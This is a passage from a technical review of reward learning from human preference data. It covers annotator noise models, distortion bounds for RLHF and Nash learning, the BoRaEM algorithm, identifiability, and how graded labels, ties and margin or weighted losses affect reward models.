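The exact bound for Nash learning is (b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b)), which is 1.08 at b = 1 and 2.07 at b = 4. Gölz and colleagues suggest b = 4.6, at which a user picks the worst possible answer over the best in 1% of comparisons between the two. At that value, the bound is about 2.34.

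Less noise makes the guarantee worse because noise carries information about preference strength. When b is small, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the range of possible gaps, so average votes are nearly proportional to average utilities. But the curve flattens when b is large, and a strong preference then adds little more to the vote than a moderate one. In practice, a small b also means the developer needs many more labels, since the votes to be measured are all close to 50%.

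The lower bound for all methods comes from different populations that produce identical comparison data. Let b = 4, and suppose 1% of users get utility 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer. The remaining 99% get 0 from A and 0.0049 from every other answer. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so no method can identify A from the data, although A's average utility is 2.07 times that of any other answer.

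Unequal noise makes this worse. If the 1% have b = 0.5 and everyone else still has b = 4, the votes are even when the majority's utility is only 0.0012. A is then 8.2 times as good on average as any other answer, but it still can't be identified from the votes. The published bounds don't cover this case because they apply only when everyone has the same b. Nash learning doesn't solve the problem, since it starts from the same pooled votes. In the four-person example, it would choose A, as the reward model does.

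The exponential result for RLHF depends on a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the answers the starting policy produces. One version of the proof's example has b = 10 and three answers.

| Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A and B nearly always lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because of its few supporters. If C appears in the data 30,000 times as often as A or B, the comparisons with C determine the fit, and B gets a higher reward than A. If the starting policy also almost never produces C, and the KL limit prevents it from learning to, training moves the policy towards B, although A is 500 times as good on average. Real data are unlikely to be this lopsided. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the starting policy. The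 unbounded result requires that the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently.

A worst-case bound therefore doesn't show how much a typical reward model loses. Brodkey and colleagues used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated noiseless choices from them. With no noise, b is infinite and so is the bound. They measured distortion separately for six overlapping groups of people, and Nash learning's distortion averaged only 1.28 in the worst group. A policy that could serve different coffees to different groups averaged 1.08. However, picking a coffee at random averaged 1.12, so there was little to lose, and Nash learning did worse by this measure than no training. They didn't test RLHF. Their measure also assumes that the same rating means the same utility for different people, which the data can't check.

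### When can one reward represent everyone?

One reward can fit the pooled votes exactly only if they pass Xing's loop test, which requires the log odds to sum to zero around every loop. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this condition to study how a reward model's internal representation of answers affects the fit. They split the avoidable part of the training loss into an embedding loss, which comes from treating different answers as the same, and an agreement cost, which comes from votes that no single set of scores can match.

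In an example from Dong and colleagues, each of three answers beats the next with two thirds of the vote, in a circle. A coarse representation that can't tell the first answer from the third must give them equal rewards, so it predicts an even split between them, when the first actually gets 33% of the vote. A finer representation distinguishes all three, but no scores fit the votes because the log odds around the loop sum to 2.08 instead of zero. Dong and colleagues prove that refining the representation never increases a standard measure of the embedding error and never decreases a lower bound on the agreement cost. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers, finer representations had a lower embedding loss and a higher agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

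A finer representation can't make the best achievable total worse, because the reward model could still give the same scores as before. If the total rises again, the cause must be the way the scores are fitted or restricted, so the experiments don't show that developers should prefer coarser representations. Coarse representations also have serious problems. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when rewards must be a linear function of fixed features, training can rank B above A even if every annotator prefers A.

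Dong and colleagues give all annotators the same amount of noise, but their condition also applies when the noise differs. The log odds around the loop sum to 0.98 for the 23 voters and 0.94 for the two annotators who both prefer A to B to C, so people who agree completely can produce almost the same misfit. Giving each annotator a separate b would remove the misfit for the two annotators, because one set of rewards would then explain both people's choices, but not for the voters, because they want different things.

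## Can each annotator's consistency be estimated together with the reward?

A developer who wants a separate b for each annotator has to record who gave each label and estimate every b along with the rewards. Annotators who often contradict the others, especially where the gap in reward is large, get a low b and so have less influence. This works when all annotators are trying to answer the same question, but if they want different things, the method treats their disagreement as error.

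### What counts as a bad annotator?

Christiano and colleagues made the simplest allowance for error. Since they assumed that everyone answers at random 10% of the time, their model is

P(A chosen over B) = 0.9 × σ(gap) + 0.05.

They don't explain why they chose 10%, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out. That paper estimates the rate from data instead, but still uses one rate for all annotators.

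Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, gave each annotator a separate error rate. Their model, Crowd-BT, mixes the right choice with the reversed one:

P(A chosen over B) = η × σ(gap) + (1 − η) × σ(−gap).

Here η is the probability that the annotator reports the true preference. It is 1 for a perfect annotator, 0.5 for a spammer who clicks at random, and 0 for someone who labels everything backwards, whether from malice or because they misread the instructions. Setting η to 0.95 for everybody gives the formula of Christiano and colleagues.

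Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, give each annotator a separate b that multiplies the gap. Their heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model is σ(b × gap). Their heterogeneous Thurstone model is Φ(b × gap / √2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In both models, a spammer has b = 0 and an adversary has a negative b.

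The table shows how often an annotator picks the better answer under each model. The values of η and b make the two weaker annotators equally accurate at a gap of 1.

| Model | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 | Gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 73% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 10% random answers | 71% | 91% | 95% |
| Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | 64% | 77% | 80% |
| Heterogeneous Bradley-Terry, b = 0.57 | 64% | 85% | 97% |

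A bad annotator in Crowd-BT is careless and gets a fifth of even the most obvious comparisons wrong, while one in the heterogeneous models confuses similar answers but gets the obvious ones right. This difference affects the reward scale. If the annotator in the last two rows picks A 80% of the time, the heterogeneous model implies a reward gap of 2.4, but Crowd-BT implies an infinite one.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, which gives the probability of each label (A, B or a tie) for each true preference. The matrix can represent an annotator who labels too many pairs as ties, but its error rates, like η, don't depend on the size of the gap.

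Models based on these descriptions are almost equally accurate on real data. Chen and colleagues collected 12,728 judgments of which of two passages was harder to read. Ordinary Bradley-Terry, at its best setting, ordered 68.2% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.6% for an earlier model with a separate noise level for each annotator and 69.8% for Crowd-BT.

### How BoRaEM fits the model

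*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fits the same heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model as Jin and colleagues, but with a faster algorithm, BoRaEM. Each comparison contributes σ(b × d) to the likelihood, where σ is the logistic function, b is a parameter specific to the annotator, and d is the reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one. Estimating the b values and rewards together is hard because the model multiplies them inside the logistic function.

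BoRaEM gets rid of the curve with a mathematical identity. Writing z for b × d,

σ(z) = ½ e^(z/2) × E[exp(−ωz²/2)],

where ω is a random variable with what statisticians call a Pólya-Gamma distribution, and E takes the average over it. If we knew ω, the log of each comparison's contribution would be z/2 − ωz²/2 plus a constant. This is quadratic in z, so it is easy to maximize. Since we don't know ω, the algorithm alternates between estimating it and maximizing:

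1. Start with b = 0.8 for every annotator and a reward of 0 for every item.
2. Calculate z for each comparison from the current values, and replace ω with its average, κ = tanh(z/2) / (2z). This is 0.25 when z is 0 and 0.15 when z is 3 or −3.
3. Hold the rewards fixed and set each annotator's b to Σd / (2 Σκd²), summing over that annotator's comparisons.
4. Hold the b values fixed and choose the rewards that minimize Σκ(bd − 1/(2κ))² over all comparisons. This is a weighted least-squares problem, which a computer solves as a set of linear equations.
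5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they settle. Then subtract the average reward from every reward, divide the rewards by their root mean square, multiply every b by that same number, and return to step 2.

On the first pass, step 4 has to come before step 3, because d is 0 for every comparison while all the rewards are 0.

Suppose an annotator has judged ten pairs, all with a current gap of 1, and picked the higher-reward item eight times. Then Σd is 8 − 2 = 6. At b = 0.8, κ is 0.237, so the new b is 6 / (2 × 10 × 0.237) = 1.26. The next round gives 1.36, and further rounds approach 1.39, which is the log odds of 80%.

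BoRaEM also adds a penalty that pulls each b towards 0. With the default penalty and the same gaps, this annotator's b would be 0.90 instead of 1.39, while someone with the same 80% record over 100 comparisons would get 1.31. People who label few comparisons therefore count for less, even if they are just as careful.

Shejole and colleagues prove that every round raises the likelihood and that steps 3 and 4 end close to the best possible values for that round. The second result assumes that all rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and that b is at most 1. Two rewards can then differ by at most 0.2, and at that gap even the best annotator picks the better item only 55% of the time, whereas many real choices are much more lopsided.

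### How well it works

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two public datasets. In the first, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments of which of two faces was older, with the true ages as the correct answers. The second is a version of the reading data, with 11,763 judgments from 624 workers. The table shows the share of pairs each method ordered correctly and its running time.

| Method | Faces | Time | Passages | Time |
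|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 0.9 s | 68.04% | 1.4 s |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 138 s | 70.02% | 84 s |
| Heterogeneous Thurstone | 79.17% | 41 s | 69.30% | 46 s |
| Heterogeneous Bradley-Terry | 79.20% | 83 s | 69.53% | 78 s |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 7 s | 69.59% | 8 s |

They also tried three other methods. RankCentrality ranks items by a random walk over the comparisons, FactorBT accounts for irrelevant cues such as an item's position on the screen, and BARP accounts for bias towards groups of items. None of the three came first on either dataset.

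Estimating b hardly helped on the face dataset. One likely reason is that its creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age difference. BoRaEM's advantage over the model of Jin and colleagues is speed, as we would expect, since the two fit the same formula in different ways.

Separate b values helped much more when the researchers added spammers to the face data. The number added ranged from 10% to 80% of the number of original workers, so spammers made up as much as 44% of the pool. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side and some reversed their answers. BoRaEM and the two heterogeneous models held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while the other methods got substantially worse. At 44% of the pool, random choosers reduce a 95% majority to 75%, and spammers who reverse their answers reduce it to 55%. A model with separate b values can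 give no weight to the random votes and flip the reversed ones, which makes the reversed votes as useful as honest ones.

Estimating b and the reward together requires knowing or assuming which group of annotators is honest, because reversing the sign of every b and every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. Jin and colleagues note this and start every b at 1, on the assumption that most annotators are trustworthy. In one of their simulations, Shejole and colleagues drew b uniformly from −1 to 1, which makes any ranking and its reverse equally likely to have produced the data. No method could consistently find the right ranking from those comparisons alone, yet the paper reports that BoRaEM did well. It also reports identical performance whether the algorithm starts from a positive b or its negative, which should produce opposite rankings. Both results suggest that the evaluation corrected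 the sign using information a developer wouldn't have.

Estimating b can also make rankings worse when data are scarce, because every extra parameter adds error. In BoRaEM's simulations without adversaries, plain Bradley-Terry did better when there were few comparisons. Jin and colleagues found a similar but small loss when all annotators had the same b. They simulated nine annotators who each made about 76 comparisons among 20 items, and scored the rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the right order and 0 for an unrelated one. Estimating separate b values lowered tau from 0.82 to 0.81 when all nine annotators had b = 2.5, but raised it from 0.71 to 0.88 when three had b = 10 and six had b = 0.25.

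Reward model data are scarcer still, since each language-model answer typically appears in one comparison, whereas each face appears in about 55. A developer therefore has to estimate b through a network that generalizes between answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) does this with PRISM, the dataset of answers that people scored out of 100. It turns the scores into comparisons and trains a reward model together with a "rationality model", which predicts b from an annotator's background and the context. This needs far fewer parameters than estimating a separate b for each person, but people with the same recorded characteristics get the same b in the same context.

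### Ratios without a unit

Suppose two annotators have the same rewards and judge the same pair many times. One picks A 95% of the time and the other 70%. Their log odds are 2.94 and 0.85, and the reward gap is the same for both, so the first annotator's b must be 3.5 times the second's. If they differ only in noise, the ratio of their log odds should be the same for every pair they both judge, which the developer can check.

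Annotators don't all have to judge the same pairs. If Ana's comparisons overlap with Ben's and Ben's overlap with Chloe's, we can work out the ratio of Ana's consistency to Chloe's. But if one group judges only poems and another only medical answers, and nothing connects the two, we can't estimate the ratio between the groups from the data.

Even with perfect overlap, the absolute size of b remains unknown, because doubling every b and halving every gap leaves every choice probability unchanged. BoRaEM fixes the scale by convention, setting the root mean square of the rewards to 1. A dataset about trivial matters and a dataset about life and death would therefore get rewards of the same typical size. For the same reason, Shejole and colleagues' description of an annotator with b = 1 as perfect shouldn't be taken literally. At a gap of 1, this annotator picks the worse item 27% of the time.

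To measure b in absolute terms, a researcher has to know some reward gap in advance. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) set the gap by telling people which reward to aim for in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*. For example, the instructions might fix how much each coloured square on a route is worth. If one route is worth 2 more than another and a person picks it 73% of the time, then b × 2 = 1, so b = 0.5. If the same person later splits 73% to 27% between two routes of unknown value, the gap between them must also be 2.

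This works only if b stays the same when the person moves from the known reward to their own preferences. A developer could give annotators a points scheme for judging answers, but applying it may be much easier than deciding which answer is better. Ghosal and colleagues say they chose this calibration method for simplicity rather than practicality.

### The cost of a wrong b

Ghosal and colleagues used calibration to study how much a wrong b matters. In their simulations, a person guides a robot through a small grid of coloured squares by comparing routes, demonstrating a good one or stopping the robot. The learner assigns probabilities to 1,000 possible rewards and updates them after five pieces of feedback. The researchers gave it the true b, a default of 1, or an estimate from calibration with four known rewards.

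The calibrated learner did about as well as the learner given the true b, and much better than the default when the simulated person was very noisy. Overestimating b did far more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a learner thinks it equally likely that A is better than B by 1 and that B is better than A by 1. A is better, but the person slips and picks B. If the learner assumes b = 1, the probability it assigns to A being better falls from 50% to 27%. If it assumes b = 5, that probability falls to 0.7%, and if it assumes b = 0.2, only to 45%. Underestimating b means the learner needs more evidence, which is less harmful than treating every slip as near proof. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

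This advice doesn't carry over directly to the reward scale, because their learner chooses from a fixed list of rewards, while an ordinary reward model can stretch or shrink its gaps to fit the votes. If a developer assumes b = 5 for everyone when it is really 1, the gaps come out a fifth as large but in the right order, and lowering λ corrects them. If the assumed b is too low, the gaps come out too large, and the trained model moves too far from its starting point. Errors that differ between annotators are harder to repair, because they change how much each annotator's votes count.

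Fitting b also helps with some people who are biased rather than noisy. In the simulations, it improved learning from people who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moments, but not from people who were too optimistic about what would happen. A study with seven real users gave similar results to the simulations. Fitting b helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by adding slippery controls, and made little difference to comparisons, which users found easy.

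### Whom to ask

A doctor may judge medical answers more reliably than poems. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) therefore let each annotator's b depend on the pair being compared. They trained simulated robots on feedback from four artificial teachers with different specialities, and for each question asked either a random teacher or the one with the highest b. On a walking task, asking the teacher with the highest b instead of a random one raised the average score from 259 to 890. On a pole-balancing task, the score rose from 396 to 756, but this difference is much less certain, with five runs and a standard deviation of over 300 in each condition.

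The algorithm was given every teacher's b, which a developer wouldn't have. If b varies by topic, the developer can still estimate which annotators are more reliable on medical questions when they share the same preferences. But estimating b for each person doesn't remove noise that affects a whole topic.

The most consistent annotator isn't always the best one to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that someone who never makes mistakes reveals which option is better but not by how much. A standard measure of how much one choice reveals about the size of the gap between two options is b² × p(1 − p), where b is the annotator's consistency and p is the probability of picking the better option. At a gap of 1, this is 0.20 for b = 1, 0.44 for b = 2.4 and only 0.005 for b = 10. The measure is highest for an annotator who picks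 the better option about 92% of the time.

Barnett and colleagues built an algorithm that queries the teacher expected to improve its reward estimate the most. They tested it on simulated restaurant choices with 21 teachers, whose b values ran from 0 to 4. It learned the reward more accurately than strategies that always asked the most consistent teacher, asked one at random or always asked one with b = 1. It tended to query consistent teachers first, to find out which option was better, and noisier ones later, to find out by how much. The method again requires known b values and relies on mistakes following the logistic curve. If mistakes come from inattention, as in Crowd-BT, their frequency reveals much less about the reward gap between the options.

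Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm for when the developer doesn't know which annotators are reliable. It chooses a pair and an annotator together, and sometimes uses an easy question just to test the annotator. In simulations, this testing helped when many annotators were unreliable and was unnecessary when nearly all were good. On the reading data, they report reaching 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labels. That is only about 63% accuracy, and guessing would score 50%.

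### When a different taste looks like noise

The main objection to these methods is that someone with unusual preferences looks like a bad annotator. The tests above don't address this objection, because ages and reading levels have right answers. Jin and colleagues collected judgments of countries' populations because rankings of films would depend on personal taste.

Suppose ten annotators all have b = 2. Seven prefer detailed answers to short ones by 1, and three prefer short answers by 1. If we count everyone's units equally, detailed answers are better by 0.4 on average. A model with one shared reward can fit the votes perfectly by giving detailed answers an advantage of 1 and the three dissenters b = −2. It then treats the three as adversaries, counting each of their votes for a short answer as evidence for detailed ones. Pooling the votes without separate b values gives detailed answers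 an advantage of 0.31 in the same unit, which is closer to the average. Forbidding negative values of b would stop the reversal, but the three would then get b = 0 and have no influence.

Annotators who disagree with the others only some of the time also lose influence. For example, an annotator might agree with everyone else about accuracy but have the opposite taste in tone. If this annotator judges as many pairs on tone as on accuracy, all with a gap of 1, and never makes a mistake, Σd is 0 and BoRaEM sets b to 0. The model then ignores all of the annotator's judgments, including those about accuracy.

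Methods for language models often make the assumption that causes this. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* assumes that each comparison has one true preference, even on controversial or subjective topics. *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows chatbot users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. It estimates how attentive each user is from how often they favour the stronger model's answer, and trains only on the attentive users' labels. A careful user who likes the weaker model's style would therefore look inattentive.

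The estimates from PRISM raise the same concern. The rationality model's coefficient for people somewhat familiar with language models was 0.203, compared with 0.009 for fluent English speakers. These coefficients may reflect how carefully people judged. But the reward model is the same for everyone, so if people familiar with language models want different answers, that can show up only as a difference in rationality.

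### Separating dissent from carelessness

The most direct remedy is to estimate a separate reward for each person. An annotator who reliably prefers short answers then gets a reward that is higher for short answers, instead of a negative b. But different people's reward gaps then have no common scale, so even the ratios between their b values can no longer be estimated. Separate rewards also need far more data per person. The workers who judged faces made about 61 comparisons each, far too few to learn a detailed reward from scratch.

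Estimating one reward for each group is a compromise. It pools the data of everyone in a group, and the developer can again compare their b values if they want the same things. To average the groups' rewards, the developer must still decide how much a gap in one group is worth in another. The developer must also find the right groups, and the original problem remains for anyone whose tastes are unusual within their group.

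Gold questions, which have known answers, can identify careless annotators without penalizing anyone for their taste. Chen and colleagues found that very few can be enough to determine which group of annotators is honest. In a simulation where the average η was 0.33, Crowd-BT ordered only 11% of pairs correctly when it initially treated every annotator as reliable, but 90% when it started from each annotator's record on five gold questions.

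However, five questions are too few to judge any one person. A spammer has a 19% chance of getting at least four right, and someone who is right 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of getting all five. Each gold question also uses a label that could have gone to a new pair. Getting obvious factual questions right doesn't show that someone reads two long answers carefully. If no expert answers are available, Chen and colleagues suggest using pairs on which more than ten annotators voted and at least 90% agreed. For questions of taste, this would measure an annotator's reliability by agreement with the majority.

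Repeated comparisons instead check each person's answers against their own earlier ones. A dissenter with b = 2 and a gap of −1 picks the short answer 88% of the time, and so gives the same answer both times in 79% of repeats, compared with 50% for someone who clicks at random. About 20 repeats would usually be enough to tell them apart. But the workers in the reading data made only 19 comparisons each on average, so the test would roughly double their work. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading it would also pass every time.

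## What do graded labels, ties and rankings add?

The methods in the previous section learn about noise from winners alone, so they can estimate the ratios between annotators' b values but not the absolute size of a reward gap. An annotator who has read two answers could report more than a winner with little extra effort, for instance that one answer is much better or that neither is better. These labels can separate preference strength from noise, which plain choices can't do, but the developer must know or assume how large a reward gap a grade such as "much better" represents.

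### What each format records

| Format | What the annotator reports | What it can add to a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way choice | A or B | Nothing |
| Choice with ties | A, B or no difference | Whether an even vote comes from people who see no difference |
| Graded comparison | A winner and a degree, usually on a four- to seven-point scale | How large the difference seems |
| Separate ratings | A score for each answer | Whether both answers are good or both are bad |
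| Ranking | An order of three or more answers | Which preferences the same person holds together |

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to score each answer on a five-point scale, then to compare the two answers and grade the strength of their preference. These grades correlated with the differences in helpfulness scores at 0.90. The comparisons still captured distinctions that the scores missed, since annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores.

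Ratings help a developer discard every answer below a fixed standard, because the winner of a comparison may only be the better of two poor answers. Rankings avoid the calibration problems of ratings and force people to distinguish between items, but *Modeling Preferences* (2023) notes that they are coarse and take more mental effort.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds an absolute quality level to ordinary comparisons by labelling each answer "good", "normal" or "bad". Its reward model assigns a probability to every score on a fixed scale, and each label corresponds to one part of that scale. Across four model sizes, adding the labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. These benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model prefers the right answer, so they would miss much of what an absolute level adds.

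### When a grade can reveal the noise

An ordinary fit got the relative sizes of the gaps wrong on the two prompts discussed earlier. The better medical answer led by 4 with a noise scale q of 4, and the better poem led by 1 with a q of 0.5. If annotators say "much better" whenever they perceive a difference greater than 3, they give the better answer this grade with probability σ((gap − 3)/q).

| Pair | Choose the better answer | Call it "much better" | Log odds of each |
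|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 73% | 56% | 1.00 and 0.25 |
| Poems | 88% | 2% | 2.00 and −4.00 |

The log odds are gap/q for the choice and (gap − 3)/q for the grade, so their difference is 3/q. For the medical answers the difference is 0.75, which gives q = 4 and a gap of 4. For the poems the difference is 6, which gives q = 0.5 and a gap of 1. With the grades, the estimated gap for the poems is correctly a quarter of the gap for the medical answers.

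This calculation requires many labels for each pair and a threshold for "much better" that is the same amount of reward on both prompts. If annotators choose "much better" when they can see the difference clearly, the threshold rises with the noise. With a threshold of 3q, the two log odds differ by 3 on every prompt, so the grades give no information about q. Khorasani and colleagues likewise point out that if the spacing of the thresholds can vary freely between prompts, it can compensate for any change in the noise.

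### How a grade enters the loss

Developers can't do this calculation with only one label per pair, so they usually build the grade into the training loss. In the table, d is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. The last two columns show the reward gap that minimizes the average loss when 70% of annotators choose A, 30% choose B and everyone uses the same grade.

| Grade treated as | Loss for one label | All say "slightly better" | All say "much better" |
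|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary Bradley-Terry) | −log σ(d) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| A margin m of 1 or 3 | −log σ(d − m) | 1.43 | 3.29 |
| A weight m of 1 or 3 | −m × log σ(d) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| A soft label s of 75% or 95% | −s × log σ(d) − (1 − s) × log σ(−d) | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| A range between thresholds | −log P(that grade) | 0.45 | 3.29 |

Meta used margins in 2023 to train the reward models for Llama 2. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists them as 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the data grew. DPO with an offset (ODPO) uses the same loss, with d as the reward gap that the language model implies.

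A soft label replaces a certain win with a probability. If "much better" means 95%, one such label trains the model toward a reward gap of 2.94. If "slightly better" means 75%, the gap is 1.10. The gaps in the table are smaller because the labels for B reduce them.

The thresholds come from ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories. Afsharrad and colleagues assume that an annotator perceives the reward gap plus logistic noise and reports which range the result falls in. The table uses thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on each side of zero. If the true gap is 2, annotators say "much better" 27% of the time, "better" 35%, "slightly better" 19% and "about equal" 11%. They favour the other answer the remaining 8% of the time. In the real method, training fits the thresholds along with the rewards.

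For the top grade, the ordinal loss is a margin loss, because the perceived difference exceeds a threshold t with probability σ(d − t). The two losses differ for lower grades. Under an ordinal model, "slightly better" is evidence that the gap is not large, and the loss on a single such label is lowest when d is halfway between the thresholds, at 1.0 in this example. A margin loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so any grade can only push the gap wider.

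### The optimum of the weighted loss

HelpSteer2-Preference introduced the weighted loss, which Wang and colleagues call scaled Bradley-Terry. A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the comparison three times. Let p be the share of annotators who choose A, and let m_A and m_B be the mean weights of the labels for A and for B. The average loss for the pair is

−p × m_A × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × m_B × log σ(−d),

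where d is now A's reward minus B's. Its slope is (1 − p) × m_B × σ(d) − p × m_A × (1 − σ(d)). Setting this to zero gives

d = log(p × m_A / ((1 − p) × m_B)).

If the annotators who prefer A and those who prefer B use the same grades, the weights cancel, which is why 0.85 appears twice in the table. If 70% of annotators call A slightly better and 30% call B much better, the gap is log(0.7 / 0.9) = −0.25, so B ranks first even though most annotators prefer A.

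The quantity p × m_A is the total stated strength in favour of A, divided by the number of annotators. For a single pair, the weighted loss therefore ranks the answer with more total stated strength first. If the weights are proportional to true preference strength, that answer also has the higher average reward, which an ordinary vote can't guarantee. The weighting also gives more influence to people who use strong grades, whether or not they care more.

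The size of the gap is less informative than its sign. The spelling fix and the medical correction both win every comparison, so without a penalty their gaps are infinite under both the weighted loss and the margin loss, even if annotators call one "slightly better" and the other "much better". With the small penalty used earlier (k = 0.1), the ordinary loss gives both corrections a gap of 1.6. The weighted loss gives 1.6 for the spelling fix and 2.4 for the medical correction, and the margin loss gives 2.2 and 3.6. The weighted and margin losses both give the medical correction the larger gap, but how much larger depends on the penalty and on the numbers that the developer assigned to the grades.

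### Which use of grades works best?

Wang and colleagues compared several losses on the same prompts and answers, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the base model. They also trained a regression model, which predicts the helpfulness score of one answer at a time. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons in which the reward model should score the better answer higher.

| Reward model | Trained from the base model | Trained from the regression model |
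|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Weight | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% | |

Weighting beat both other comparison losses and was the only one to improve on the regression model it started from. Extrapolating the weighted model's parameter changes raised its accuracy to 94.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little as long as training uses the strength information. The evidence is modest, since the differences are about a point. Language models trained with the same three losses in DPO scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test of helpfulness, with confidence intervals of nearly 3 points in each direction.

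Later results don't show a clear winner among the simple methods. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three smaller models on each of two HelpSteer datasets. Averaging their RewardBench results over the six combinations gives 78.5% for learned thresholds, 76.8% for weights, 75.4% for margins and 73.8% for soft labels. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, thresholds were again highest at 63.8%, but margins beat weights, 62.8% to 62.0%. Thresholds were the best method tested in 7 of the 12 comparisons.

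Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether their model could predict the grade itself, which is closer to measuring preference strength. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 comparisons, it was within one level of the annotators' grade 72.5% of the time. Much of this accuracy is possible without a model. About 55% of HelpSteer2's averaged grades are zero or "slightly better", so always guessing zero would be within one level about 55% of the time. The researchers also fitted thresholds to already trained margin, weight and soft-label models, but these were within one level less than half the time, which is worse than always guessing zero.

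The paper also reports that on pairs the model ranked wrongly, the average reward gap was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for ordinary Bradley-Terry. This doesn't show that its mistakes were milder. Dividing every reward by eight would shrink the gap by a similar amount without changing any rankings, so the two models' gaps can't be compared until they are on a common scale. The fall in the number of mistakes, from 433 to 282, is evidence of better rankings.

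### Ties and forced choices

HelpSteer2-Preference has no tie option because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage neutral answers and make annotators look for small differences. But an annotator who finds no difference still has to choose, and the resulting label looks like any other preference.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate the effect with the Rao-Kupper model, which dates from 1967:

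P(A wins) = σ(d − log θ) and P(B wins) = σ(−d − log θ),

with a tie otherwise. This is the ordinal model with one threshold, log θ, on each side of zero. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and at θ = 2 two equally good answers tie a third of the time. If people who see a tie choose at random when forced, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit returns

d + log((2θ + (1 + θ²) × e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ × e^(−d))),

which is always closer to zero than the true gap. At θ = 2, a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.90 and a gap of 3 to 2.80.

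This bias, which Liu and colleagues call significant, is large only when ties are very common. If people call a share t of equally good pairs ties, small gaps shrink by a proportion t², which is 6% when t is a quarter and 44% when it is two thirds. Even a large shrinkage would be harmless if it were uniform, because a developer could cancel it by adjusting λ. The distortion matters more if people see ties much more often on some prompts than on others, or if, when forced to choose, they favour something such as length instead of picking at random. Liu and colleagues' language models did better when trained with ties, but other language models, not people, had labelled those ties.

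Throwing tied comparisons away can cause the opposite error. Under the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 2, a true gap of 1 becomes 1.31 if the developer fits only the decisive choices. Under a model that Davidson proposed in 1970, it stays at 1. Davidson's model makes the probabilities of A winning, a tie and B winning proportional to

e^(d/2), ν and e^(−d/2),

where a larger ν means more ties. The odds of A against B are then e^d, as in Bradley-Terry, so discarding the ties does no harm. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) and Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, adapt DPO to data with ties.

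A tie option can also help explain why people disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous two-way choices reveal only the average direction of preference. An even vote might mean that people have lasting differences in taste, that they had no preference but were made to choose, or both. Letting people abstain measures how many have no preference, and repeating the comparison with the same people measures lasting differences. The paper constructs three datasets that can't be told apart from the votes alone, because they have the same distribution of vote shares. The developer should average out noise in one, personalize the answers in another, and ask users what they meant in the third.

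### Combining margins with a noise scale

In September 2026 Khorasani and colleagues published a version of DPO that uses grades and allows the noise to vary between prompts. They tested two ways of combining the margin m with the noise scale q:

- dividing before subtracting the margin, with the loss −log σ(gap/q − m)
- dividing after subtracting the margin, with the loss −log σ((gap − m)/q)

Suppose m and q are both 2. If the loss divides the reward gap by q before subtracting m, the gap has to exceed 4 to meet the margin. If it subtracts m first, the gap only has to exceed 2, but the loss penalizes a shortfall less steeply than it would at q = 1. The first order treats a grade as a number of noise units, and the second treats it as an amount of reward. Only the second matches the example of the medical answers and poems, in which "much better" had the same threshold on both prompts.

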